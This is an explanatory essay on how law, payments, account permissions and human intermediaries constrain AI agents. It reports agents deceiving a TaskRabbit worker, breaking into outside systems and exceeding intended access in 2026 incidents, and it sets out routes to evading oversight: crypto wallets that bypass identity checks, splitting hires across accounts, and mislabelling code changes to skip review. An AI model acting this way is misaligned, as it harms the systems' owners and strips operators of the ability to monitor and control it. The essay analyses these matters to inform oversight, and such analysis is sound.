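Suppose Hana told the agent to spend no more than $200, and it orders $20,000 worth of paper. If an employee had done this, a court would ask whether Hana had given the stationer reason to believe that the employee had authority to place such an order. If she had, she would have to pay, and might recover the money from the employee. If she had not, the stationer could usually sue the employee for claiming authority he lacked. Nobody can sue the software, so either Hana or the stationer has to bear the loss.

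Section 14 does not settle which of them bears it. Under ordinary contract law, Hana would probably have to pay if the order looked normal, but she might not have to if the stationer knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake. The Act's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. But the drafters foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to adapt the law to them.

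In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on contracts made by trading programs. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had left its trading programs with almost no prices to work from, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Because the software had no knowledge of its own, the majority asked what its programmer had known. He had not set the price in order to exploit somebody's mistake, so the contracts were valid. That test suits a program with fixed rules but is harder to apply to an AI agent whose developer could not have predicted the deal, or even the kind of goods involved.

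The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) covered unexpected actions by automated systems in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force until a country enacts it. The parties can agree on who an automated system's action is attributed to. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

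If Hana's office has two employees and has never spent more than $200 on paper, the stationer should probably be suspicious of a $20,000 order. A $400 order would look normal, so Hana would have to pay for it even if it surprised her.

Courts would still have to decide what a user can "reasonably have expected". Anybody who runs an AI agent knows that it sometimes behaves oddly. If that general knowledge is enough to make an action expected, almost nothing an agent does is unexpected, and the provision protects hardly anyone. If an order counts as expected only when the user could have foreseen that particular order, she can easily pass that half of the test, and the outcome depends on what the seller knew. The seller may also be using software, in which case the problem in *Quoine* arises again.

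### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot that contradicted its company's policy. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The answer linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay.

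Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

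The ruling does not bind other courts, and because it rests on negligence, Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot's promise had changed the terms of the ticket. Moffatt won only because he had reasonably relied on a believable answer. In December 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, but he could hardly have persuaded a court that he believed the offer.

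### Why a bank needs an identified customer

A bank deposit is legally a debt. If Hana deposits $1,000, the bank owes her $1,000, and she can sue for it. An AI system cannot be a creditor, so an account in its name would belong to nobody.

Laws against money laundering add a practical barrier. Since 2003, US banks have had to collect each new individual customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify their identity. When the customer is a company, a rule adopted in 2016 generally requires the bank to identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of it and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. Even Grace's two companies that own each other would have to name that manager.

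These checks happen mainly when the account opens. Afterwards, an agent with Hana's password or card number can spend her money, and the payment appears to the bank to come from her. The bank may block a payment that looks unusual for her, but ordinary purchases give it little reason to.

US rules on electronic transfers usually protect consumers from unauthorised payments, meaning transfers by "a person other than the consumer" who had no authority to make them. If a consumer gives someone her card or access code, that person's transfers generally aren't covered until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. How these rules apply to AI agents is unsettled. A court might treat an agent like a friend to whom the consumer lent her card, or as a tool whose transfers are her own. Either way, she would probably have to pay for its overspending.

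### Card payments with built-in limits

Card networks are trying to prevent overspending. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Both use tokens, which are substitute numbers that a merchant can charge without seeing the real card number.

Suppose Hana approves a payment token that works at one hotel, for up to $300, until Friday. The hotel sends its charge to the card network, which passes it to Hana's bank. If the amount, merchant or date falls outside what Hana approved, the network or the bank can refuse the charge. A thief who copied the token would face the same limits.

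How much a token restrains an agent depends on its settings. A limit of $50 per purchase, with no overall cap, would let the agent spend $5,000 in a hundred purchases. It is also hard to tell from the amount, merchant and date whether the agent bought the right thing, so a $290 booking for the wrong week would go through. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to address this by having the customer digitally sign a record of what she wants. The record could help settle a dispute with the hotel, though somebody still has to compare it with the booking.

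The limits also have no effect if Hana has typed her full card number into the agent's instructions, because the agent can then use the number at any shop that accepts it, up to her ordinary credit limit.

### Wallets without a named customer

A cryptocurrency wallet does not require a bank or a named customer. It depends on a private key, a secret number that can produce digital signatures. To send bitcoin, the holder signs a message with the key. Computers on the bitcoin network check that the signature matches the sending address and that the address has enough money, but they do not check who signed. A program can generate a key in a fraction of a second, so an AI agent can create a wallet as easily as a person can.

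With a wallet, the agent no longer needs Ben to hold its money. But anyone who copies the wallet's key can also spend the money, and the agent cannot sue them. The key has to be stored on some machine, and the money is only as safe as that machine. If it is a server that Ben manages, he can probably read the key.

Controlling the key also does not determine who owns the money. If Hana deposited it, a court would probably treat it as hers. Ownership is much less clear if strangers paid the agent for translations and nobody knows who runs it.

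Cryptocurrency exchanges in most large economies have to identify customers who buy coins with dollars or euros, or who convert coins back. An AI agent can avoid that check by taking payment in coins and spending them with sellers who accept coins. But transfers on networks such as bitcoin's are public, so investigators can trace the coins, and they can learn a name from an exchange if the coins reach one.

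Issuers of stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, can also intervene. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze tokens at a particular address. The GENIUS Act, an American law of July 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this, but its price fluctuates much more than a stablecoin's.

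Sellers can also ask for identification. A shop that gives credit needs to know whom to pursue for the debt, but a seller paid in advance has less reason to ask. In May 2025 the exchange Coinbase introduced x402, which lets a website charge a program a small amount in stablecoins for each request, without the buyer needing an account with the website.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A shop may not want to deal with an AI agent even when a customer has let the agent use her account and card. *Amazon v. Perplexity* tests whether the customer's permission is enough.

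Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not permit this. In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" its efforts to identify the agent and of putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that the agent did not offer to add products to customers' existing deliveries.

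Amazon sued Perplexity in November. Perplexity responded that Amazon's real motive was advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see ads, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

The suit relied on the federal hacking statute (the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) and a similar California law. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney barred the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

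The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on August 4. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, based the decision on how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. On that evidence, the customer accessed Amazon's computers. The Assistant could not have done so under the statute, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, and Smith called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

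Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable. The company had kept sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Smith replied that the court had assumed in that case, without discussing it, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. He also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. He warned that if Perplexity were breaking the law, its customers might be guilty of helping it.

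The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as negligence, or what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to gain entry itself. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

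Ten days later, Amazon used its own terms and technology to begin blocking a different agent, Meta's AI assistant Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Customers saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" had violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon claims that Muse appears to store customers' credentials, although Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also claims that Muse does not identify itself, but Amazon evidently found a way to recognise it.

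On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, and Perplexity asked the court to dismiss it. At a hearing on November 20, the judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on December 1, the judge removed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

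Amazon has not won those claims, but they could show the limits of the August decision. If the mobile assistant contacted Amazon from Perplexity's own servers, the reasoning about the customer's browser would not apply. An agent's legal right to access a site would then depend on which computer sends the request, and few customers would know which one does.

For now, a customer's permission gives her agent considerable protection under hacking law, but it does not oblige a shop to serve the agent. Platforms may have to rely on their terms and technical measures rather than hacking law, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. Those terms bind the customer, so a shop that enforces them may have to turn away a willing buyer, whose agent can then try another shop.

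### Renting the server by card and by wallet

Suppose an agent needs a $40-a-month server for a year. With Hana's cloud account and saved card, it can start the server in minutes. The hosting company has a contract with Hana and charges her card twelve times.

Without her account or card, the agent needs $480 in stablecoins, which it might earn from translations. It also needs a hosting company that accepts them and asks for no more than an email address. Large providers usually ask for a card and often a phone number, but some smaller ones don't. The agent pays for the year in advance.

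| Gatekeeper | Operator's card | Agent's wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Can cap spending, sees the charges and can cancel | Can intervene only by controlling the agent or the machine that holds the key |
| Bank | Has identified Hana; can decline a charge and sometimes reverse it | Disappears |
| Card network | Can refuse a charge outside a token's limits | Disappears |
| Exchange | Not needed | Checks identity only if somebody uses it to obtain or convert coins |
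| Stablecoin issuer | Not needed | Can freeze the tokens at an address |
| Hosting company | Knows its customer's name and can shut the server down | May know only an email address, but can still shut the server down |

The wallet removes the two gatekeepers that routinely know who is paying, as well as the monthly charges that might have alerted Hana. The stablecoin issuer is a poor substitute for those gatekeepers because it would have to learn that something was wrong before the agent spent the money.

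The wallet is less useful for a larger project. A hundred such servers would cost $48,000 for the year, and the agent would have to earn that much or find someone to provide it. A small hosting company would also have more reason to ask questions about an order that large from an unknown customer.

### What the law prevents and what it assigns

Contract law does little to stop an agent from ordering paper or renting a server, but it usually makes somebody else responsible for the bill. That gives Hana a reason to set limits in advance, but it doesn't give one to an operator who expects to remain anonymous.

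Payment law prevents an agent from opening a bank account in its own name, and a card limit can stop a purchase before it happens. Landlords, employees and electricity companies mostly expect payment through a bank, so an agent that wanted an office and staff would need an identified person or company to pay. An agent that wants only computing power can sometimes buy it without one. If the agent misuses the server, the hosting company may have a claim against an operator it cannot find, and it may not search hard because it has already received its $480.

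## Whether account permissions hold

An agent with a rented server still needs permission for most of what it does elsewhere, such as reading a firm's files or sending mail from its accounts. Unlike contract law, account permissions can stop an agent's mistake before it happens. But operators often grant more access than a task needs, and some of the limits they believe they have set do not work.

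### Three levels of control in a cloud service

Most people and programs use a cloud service through an ordinary account, which gives them the lowest level of control. Suppose Ivan runs a software firm and gives his AI agent an account that can start test servers but not delete the customer database.

The next level is the customer's root account. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives each new customer a "root user" with complete access to the account. The customer signs in as root with the email address and password used at registration. The AWS security guideline *ACCT.02* describes root as having full ownership of the account, with permissions that the customer cannot change. It therefore advises customers to use root only for the few tasks that require it.

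A large firm may have dozens of accounts. AWS re:Post's *Centralized Root Access in AWS Organizations* discusses how to manage root access to all of them from one place. This gives the people who run the central system authority over the root user of any single account.

The provider has the most control because it owns the machines. It can suspend an account or disconnect a server without the customer's passwords. If Ivan's agent got his root password, it could delete his servers, lock out his staff and run up a large bill, but it could not stop AWS from closing the account.

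Root access to a single server is much narrower than root access to a cloud account. Ivan's agent might have root on one test server but lack permission in its cloud account to start a second.

### Why root access is a poor measure of influence

Suppose Ivan's firm uses two agents. One has root access to a test server that holds only sample data. If the agent wipes the server, Ivan can replace it in ten minutes. The other agent has no root access, but it can change the code of a program that 5,000 customers update automatically every night. A mistake in that code could reach all 5,000 by morning.

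Permission to send mail or make payments can matter more than root access, because a permission's influence depends on what is connected to it and who acts on the result. An agent that can write from the finance director's address may get a clerk to pay a $40,000 invoice, even if the agent has no access to the bank. An agent that can make payments could pay the invoice without the clerk.

Access to email can also lead to root access. AWS advises customers to protect their email and telephone services as carefully as the account itself, because both are used to recover a lost root password. An agent that manages the mailbox used for recovery may therefore be closer to gaining root access than its listed permissions indicate.

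### How permissions grow

Security engineers have recommended least privilege for half a century. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of setting permissions task by task to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Companies settled for roles with broader permissions because nobody could reset an employee's permissions each time she started a new task. At Ivan's firm, the "developer" role might include access to customer records because two of his twenty developers need it. An agent with that role can read them too, even if its only job is to correct spelling on the website.

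The paper argues that companies no longer have to accept this compromise for AI agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions it needs and grant only those. The agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. This is a good argument that limits outside a system can hold as the system improves. But the software must interpret the task correctly, and "Sort out the customer's complaint" might require a refund, a change of address or just an apology.

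The argument also holds only if the agent cannot find the credential elsewhere. Suppose one of Ivan's developers pasted the database password into a shared notes file two years ago. An agent with permission to read the notes can now get into the database, although its own permissions do not cover it. AWS recommends temporary credentials over passwords and keys that last for years, partly because an old copy of a temporary credential no longer works. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that the code-hosting service GitHub already offers tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named projects.

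That paper also warns that permissions can become excessive through a series of reasonable additions. Ivan's support agent might start in January with permission to read incoming complaints. In March he lets it read customer records so that its answers are accurate, and in June he lets it reply without approval because the queue is too long. The agent can then send any customer's record to anyone.

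Connecting an agent to more services makes such combinations harder to spot. If an agent can read from and write to ten services, it can move information from any of them to any of the other nine, which gives 90 possible routes. Someone who reviews the ten permissions separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests measuring "authority-time", which is an agent's elevated authority added up over the time it holds it. If the authority at time *t* is *a*(*t*) and the task lasts until *T*, authority-time is the integral of *a*(*t*) from 0 to *T*. If permission to change a database counts as 1 and time is measured in minutes, an agent that holds the permission for the ten minutes it needs scores 10, while one that holds it throughout an eight-hour task scores 480.

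This measure would show operators how much unnecessary authority they had granted. It would be a weaker guide to possible harm, since an agent can delete a database in a few seconds. The result also depends on how each permission is weighted, and the paper acknowledges that vague labels such as "sensitive" are a problem. The paper is a research proposal and leaves open whether showing agents these costs would change their behaviour.

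### Asking the user each time

An operator can also have the agent request extra permissions as it needs them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this to Unix operating systems, where an ordinary user can get higher privileges for one task without keeping them. Phone apps similarly ask for permission to use the camera. The paper proposes that an agent's tools declare the permissions they need, and that the software running the agent enforce them each time the agent uses a tool.

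Existing products do not always make such fine distinctions. IronClaw, one system the paper examines, has four broad permissions for its tools. Users therefore have fewer questions to answer, but each approval lets a tool do more.

Frequent permission requests are a nuisance, so developers look for ways to avoid them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer only one alternative to constant requests, AI guardrails, which use a model to judge whether an action is acceptable. Users could not always control these guardrails. Unlike a fixed rule, such as one that blocks payments above $200, a model may allow a payment one day that it blocked the day before.

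Most of the commercial agents gave users continuing control over permissions they had already granted, but few of the research systems did. This control helps only if users remember what they granted.

### What software practitioners say they would allow

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, who were more comfortable giving an agent limited, low-risk access that fitted the task. They were more cautious when an agent could change or delete something, and one said they would be "very, very extremely careful" about installing drivers or changing system settings. Some would never give an agent sensitive data or privileged access. Many of these choices resemble least privilege, although the participants often had little idea what the agent was doing with its access.

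In the survey, 57.0 percent said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor because of experience or reputation, and 55.1 percent said the same if safeguards limited risky actions.

Experience is a weak guide to rare failures. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, about 90 percent of users will have seen no harm after 100 runs each, and many may decide that it is safe to give it more access. The backups that the practitioners rely on are a better precaution against lost or damaged files, because no one has to predict which run will go wrong.

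The survey measured what people say they do, and someone who says he would never give an agent privileged access may still have given it a role that includes such access. Measuring what people actually grant would require access records, which companies seldom publish.

### NIST's work on agent identity

Operators also need to know which agent is using a permission. If Ivan's agent deletes a file through his account, the log records the deletion under Ivan's name, and he has to change his own password to shut the agent out. If the agent has a separate account, the log records the deletion under that account, and Ivan can disable it without locking himself out.

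The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security standards, released a draft concept paper on AI agents' permissions on February 5, 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) covers both how agents are identified and what they are then allowed to do. It proposes a demonstration project for agents inside companies and other organisations. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project would use commercially available technology and produce a practical guide.

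Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that one possible trial would cover agents that help write, test and release software. That choice is sensible because permission to release software can affect every customer who installs it. But the concept paper is only a plan for guidance, which depends on the project going ahead, so operators cannot yet follow it as they would a finished standard. NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the paper, and Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, was due to present the next steps on November 10.

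Giving an agent a separate identity makes its actions more visible and its access easier to withdraw, but doesn't narrow that access. If Ivan's agent has its own name in the logs and permission to pay anyone any amount, it can still empty the account. If he runs fifty copies of it under one name, he may not be able to tell from the log which copy made the payment.

### Four incidents in 2026

Four incidents in 2026 show how far an agent's actual access can exceed what its operator intended:

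- In July, OpenAI's agents gained root access to at least one machine at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.
- Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports.
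- On June 19, an OpenAI agent retrieved non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).
- In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes.

| Incident | Access the operator intended | Who noticed, and how long it took | What then stopped |
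|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | None outside OpenAI's isolated test area | Hugging Face, within five days of the start; OpenAI, six days after the intrusion ended | OpenAI later paused model training |
| Three organisations | No internet access | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case | All of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, on the day it found the first evidence |
| Medicare portal | Research on medical spending, with no permission to enter non-public parts of the portal | OpenAI, within 54 days; it told Australia 29 days after that | Services Australia, the agency responsible, began securing the portal |
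| AISI's tests | Open internet access, with the developers' misuse filters off | AISI's security team, about three days after the first action | All the runs, within about an hour |

In Anthropic's case, the company intended the test systems to be offline, and its prompts told the models that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, its evaluation partner, had left the systems connected, and the prompts could not block the connection.

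OpenAI had set up real barriers, but its agents got past them. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face began, that models under test had reached the internet. OpenAI conceded that these early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it did not expect them to use it to target real people. The agents already had this access, so they did not need to escape from anything. The broad role at Ivan's firm is similar, because an agent given access for one purpose can use it for another. AISI now plans finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. The controls will have to distinguish reading from writing, because a site that offers software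 for download may also let visitors post messages or upload files.

The harm was limited in at least some of these cases. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported that the Medicare portal held aggregated statistics rather than patients' medical histories. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, partly because a human maintainer refused an agent's code, but it acknowledged that the margin between success and failure was sometimes small and that the outcome had depended on people being alert.

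### How much the incidents say about ordinary use

None of these figures measures how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use. AISI's 8 percent comes from a single hacking exercise with safety filters off. Nine of the ten affected runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 percent of that model's runs) and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). None of the 44 runs with other models was affected. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it could not complete the task within the rules.

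Anthropic's review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but the two are hardly comparable because AISI gave all its agents internet access and counted every kind of unsanctioned action it found, while Anthropic looked for runs in which a model reached the internet and broke into a real system.

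The Medicare case is closer to ordinary use because the agent was asked to research public spending, not to hack anything. But it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Those conditions are unusual for customers but may be common inside AI companies, which often test their newest models before the safeguards are in place. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence about developers than about a shop that uses a commercial agent to answer complaints.

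Other cases may remain undiscovered. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Australia is investigating why its systems missed the Medicare breach. OpenAI found that breach only by reviewing its records of past runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other developers to do similar reviews, which would give a better idea of how common such behaviour is, at least in tests. Customers' agents are harder to review because the records may be spread across thousands of companies.

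The developers halted their systems once they knew there was a problem. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations the same day, and AISI ended its runs in about an hour. This supports the view that AI systems still depend on people who can switch them off. But the developers took days or months to notice the problem, and halting an agent could not recover the four repositories that had been downloaded.

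## Whether human intermediaries refuse or comply

An AI agent that lacks a permission can ask somebody who has it to act, or pay somebody to do a physical task such as opening a door. Any of these people could refuse, and whether they do depends largely on what they know about the request and what they would lose by refusing.

### Four roles

Suppose a food company uses an AI agent to find a new warehouse. Four people help it:

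- Karim, a freelance photographer, is a *hired hand*. The agent pays him $60 to photograph an empty building.
- Lena, who owns the company, is the agent's *client*. She asks it which city to choose and follows its advice.
- Julia, the operations manager, is an *approver*. She signs the lease that the agent has negotiated.
- Marco, a technician, is an *ally*. He thinks the agent runs the company better than Lena does, so he gives it a password that she told him to withhold.

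| Role | What the person usually knows | What might lead to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hired hand | The task and the fee, but perhaps not the purpose or that the customer is an AI system | The task looks illegal, dangerous or badly paid |
| Client | The recommendation and the reasons for it, but seldom the options that the system left out | The client's own knowledge or another adviser contradicts it |
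| Approver | The proposal and whatever evidence comes with it | The approver finds a fault, or would have to answer for one |
| Ally | That he is helping an AI system, and what he believes it wants | He no longer shares the aim, or fears that someone will catch him |

Liability gives Julia a reason to read the lease, but it gives Karim hardly any reason to ask questions, because photographing a building is legal. Julia's role can become much like Karim's, though, if she signs forty leases a day without reading them.

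### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known human intermediary in this debate is a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the research group ARC Evals (now METR) tested whether an early version of the model could get a person to help it past a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. VICE's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* reported that the model had deceived a real person to achieve its goal. The transcript that ARC Evals later published shows that the researchers gave the model considerable help.

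The researchers came up with the idea of hiring someone, and their prompt told the model to find a person who would open an account at 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They also gave the model a TaskRabbit account, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no working browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it directed and described the resulting pages to it in text.

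The model wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from the list and sent the messages. The worker soon opened the account, but 2Captcha's login page showed another CAPTCHA. The model proposed giving this CAPTCHA to a second copy of itself, which could not have seen the picture either. A researcher then replaced the model's reasoning with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

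The worker solved one CAPTCHA and then asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment. The published transcript contains no instruction to tell that lie, though the researchers had given the model a false name to use. Five minutes later the worker sent the answer to a second CAPTCHA, but the puzzle had timed out. The researcher ended the test, and the model never got into the account, for which it had paid $28.64 plus a tip.

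The test is weak evidence that GPT-4 could act alone, because it needed a researcher to operate the browser and correct a bad plan. Agents such as Perplexity's can now operate a browser themselves, so that objection matters less, but an agent still has to get an account and money.

The test provides evidence about only one person. The worker was suspicious enough to ask but couldn't check the answer, and had already finished the original job. Estimating how often workers refuse would require testing hundreds of them, including some who knew their customer was an AI system.

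### Marketplaces where agents hire people

By 2026, AI agents could hire people through services built for the purpose. On one such service, RentAHuman, an agent can search for workers by skill, location and hourly rate, and then book one. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes how the platform holds the payment in escrow and releases it when the worker completes the task.

Escrow partly makes up for an AI system's lack of standing. An agent cannot sue Karim if he takes its $60 and never goes to the building, but with escrow he does not get the money until he has done the work. The arrangement suits small, separate jobs with a clear result. It would not have stopped Ben from keeping the money an agent asked him to hold for years.

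The platform's size is harder to establish. On February 20, 2026, its homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties" (its term for jobs), but the study found only 303 active public listings. The two figures measure different things, because one listing can have places for many workers. If they covered the same jobs, the average listing would have had about 40 places.

Neither figure measures completed work, because places may stay unfilled and a count of active listings may leave out finished jobs. Some listings may also have come from people rather than agents, since people can post jobs through the website. The figures therefore measure demand for workers, but not how many agreed or refused to work for an AI system.

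A hired worker may also know too little about the plan to see a reason to refuse. Suppose an agent pays one person to photograph a building's entrances, another to ask when the guards change shifts and a third to deliver a parcel there. Each job looks harmless. The platform is better placed to notice the pattern, because all three requests might come from one account. RentAHuman also records whether a job arrived through its connection for agents or was posted by a person in a browser. An agent could hide the pattern by spreading the jobs across several accounts or platforms.

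### Approvers with more to approve

Software companies keep detailed records of approvals, so they offer some of the best evidence about approvers. A colleague usually reviews a programmer's proposed code change before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of completed changes within a year.

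Proposed changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of the changes as AI-written. The total number of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and about half continued to get a person's approval without any comment.

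People reviewed more than twice as many changes after the increase, even though they reviewed a smaller percentage of them. For every 100 changes before the increase, people reviewed 89 and let 11 through unseen. For every 310 changes after it, they reviewed about 211 and let about 99 through unseen, so the number that no human had looked at grew ninefold.

The share of changes that the company accepted fell only from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the weeks after an AI-written change, developers were hardly more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which suggests that reviewers had not begun approving changes without scrutiny.

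The stable rates also don't show that review worked. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 changes contain serious faults, reviewers catch 20 of them, and the company later undoes 5 of the remaining 10. Now suppose that only 10 changes are faulty, reviewers catch none, and the company undoes 5. The company undoes the same number in both cases, although review helped only in the first. He and his colleagues add that counting undone changes misses problems that develop slowly, and that an acceptance rate means little when the standard for acceptance may have changed. AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people would otherwise have found.

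A silent approval is equally ambiguous, because a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to criticise. After the company set its target, AI-written changes received about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developers, and took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to acceptance, which suggests that reviewers were not indifferent. A company could test its reviewers directly by planting known faults in some changes and counting how many they catch.

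Studies of other projects disagree about how often people skip review:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors may account for it.
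- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by people and AI together in its open-source sample closed without an explicit review.
- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing unreviewed, whether a person or an agent had written it.

The last two findings can both be true. If nine projects each review all ten of their changes and a tenth project accepts 1,000 without review, the typical project skips no reviews, but 92 percent of all changes go unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also found that projects that skip some reviews seem to decide what to review based on risk. They merged 69 percent of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes. That is a sensible way to use reviewers' limited attention if changes are labeled accurately, but an agent that wanted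 to avoid review would have a reason to describe its change as a test.

How quickly reviewers accept a change is also a poor measure of their care. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects accept agents' changes faster than people's on average, but changes from four of the five agents studied draw more comments. The faster acceptance may be because agents get smaller and better-defined tasks.

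Unlike Julia, programmers can also run a change before accepting it and usually undo it afterwards. A lease can't be tested in advance, and it binds the company for years.

### Clients and persuasion

The system's advice shapes what a client such as Lena wants before she accepts or refuses a finished proposal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compares how far AI systems and human experts can move people's opinions. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

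In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic. AI persuaders shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control chats did.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
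| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
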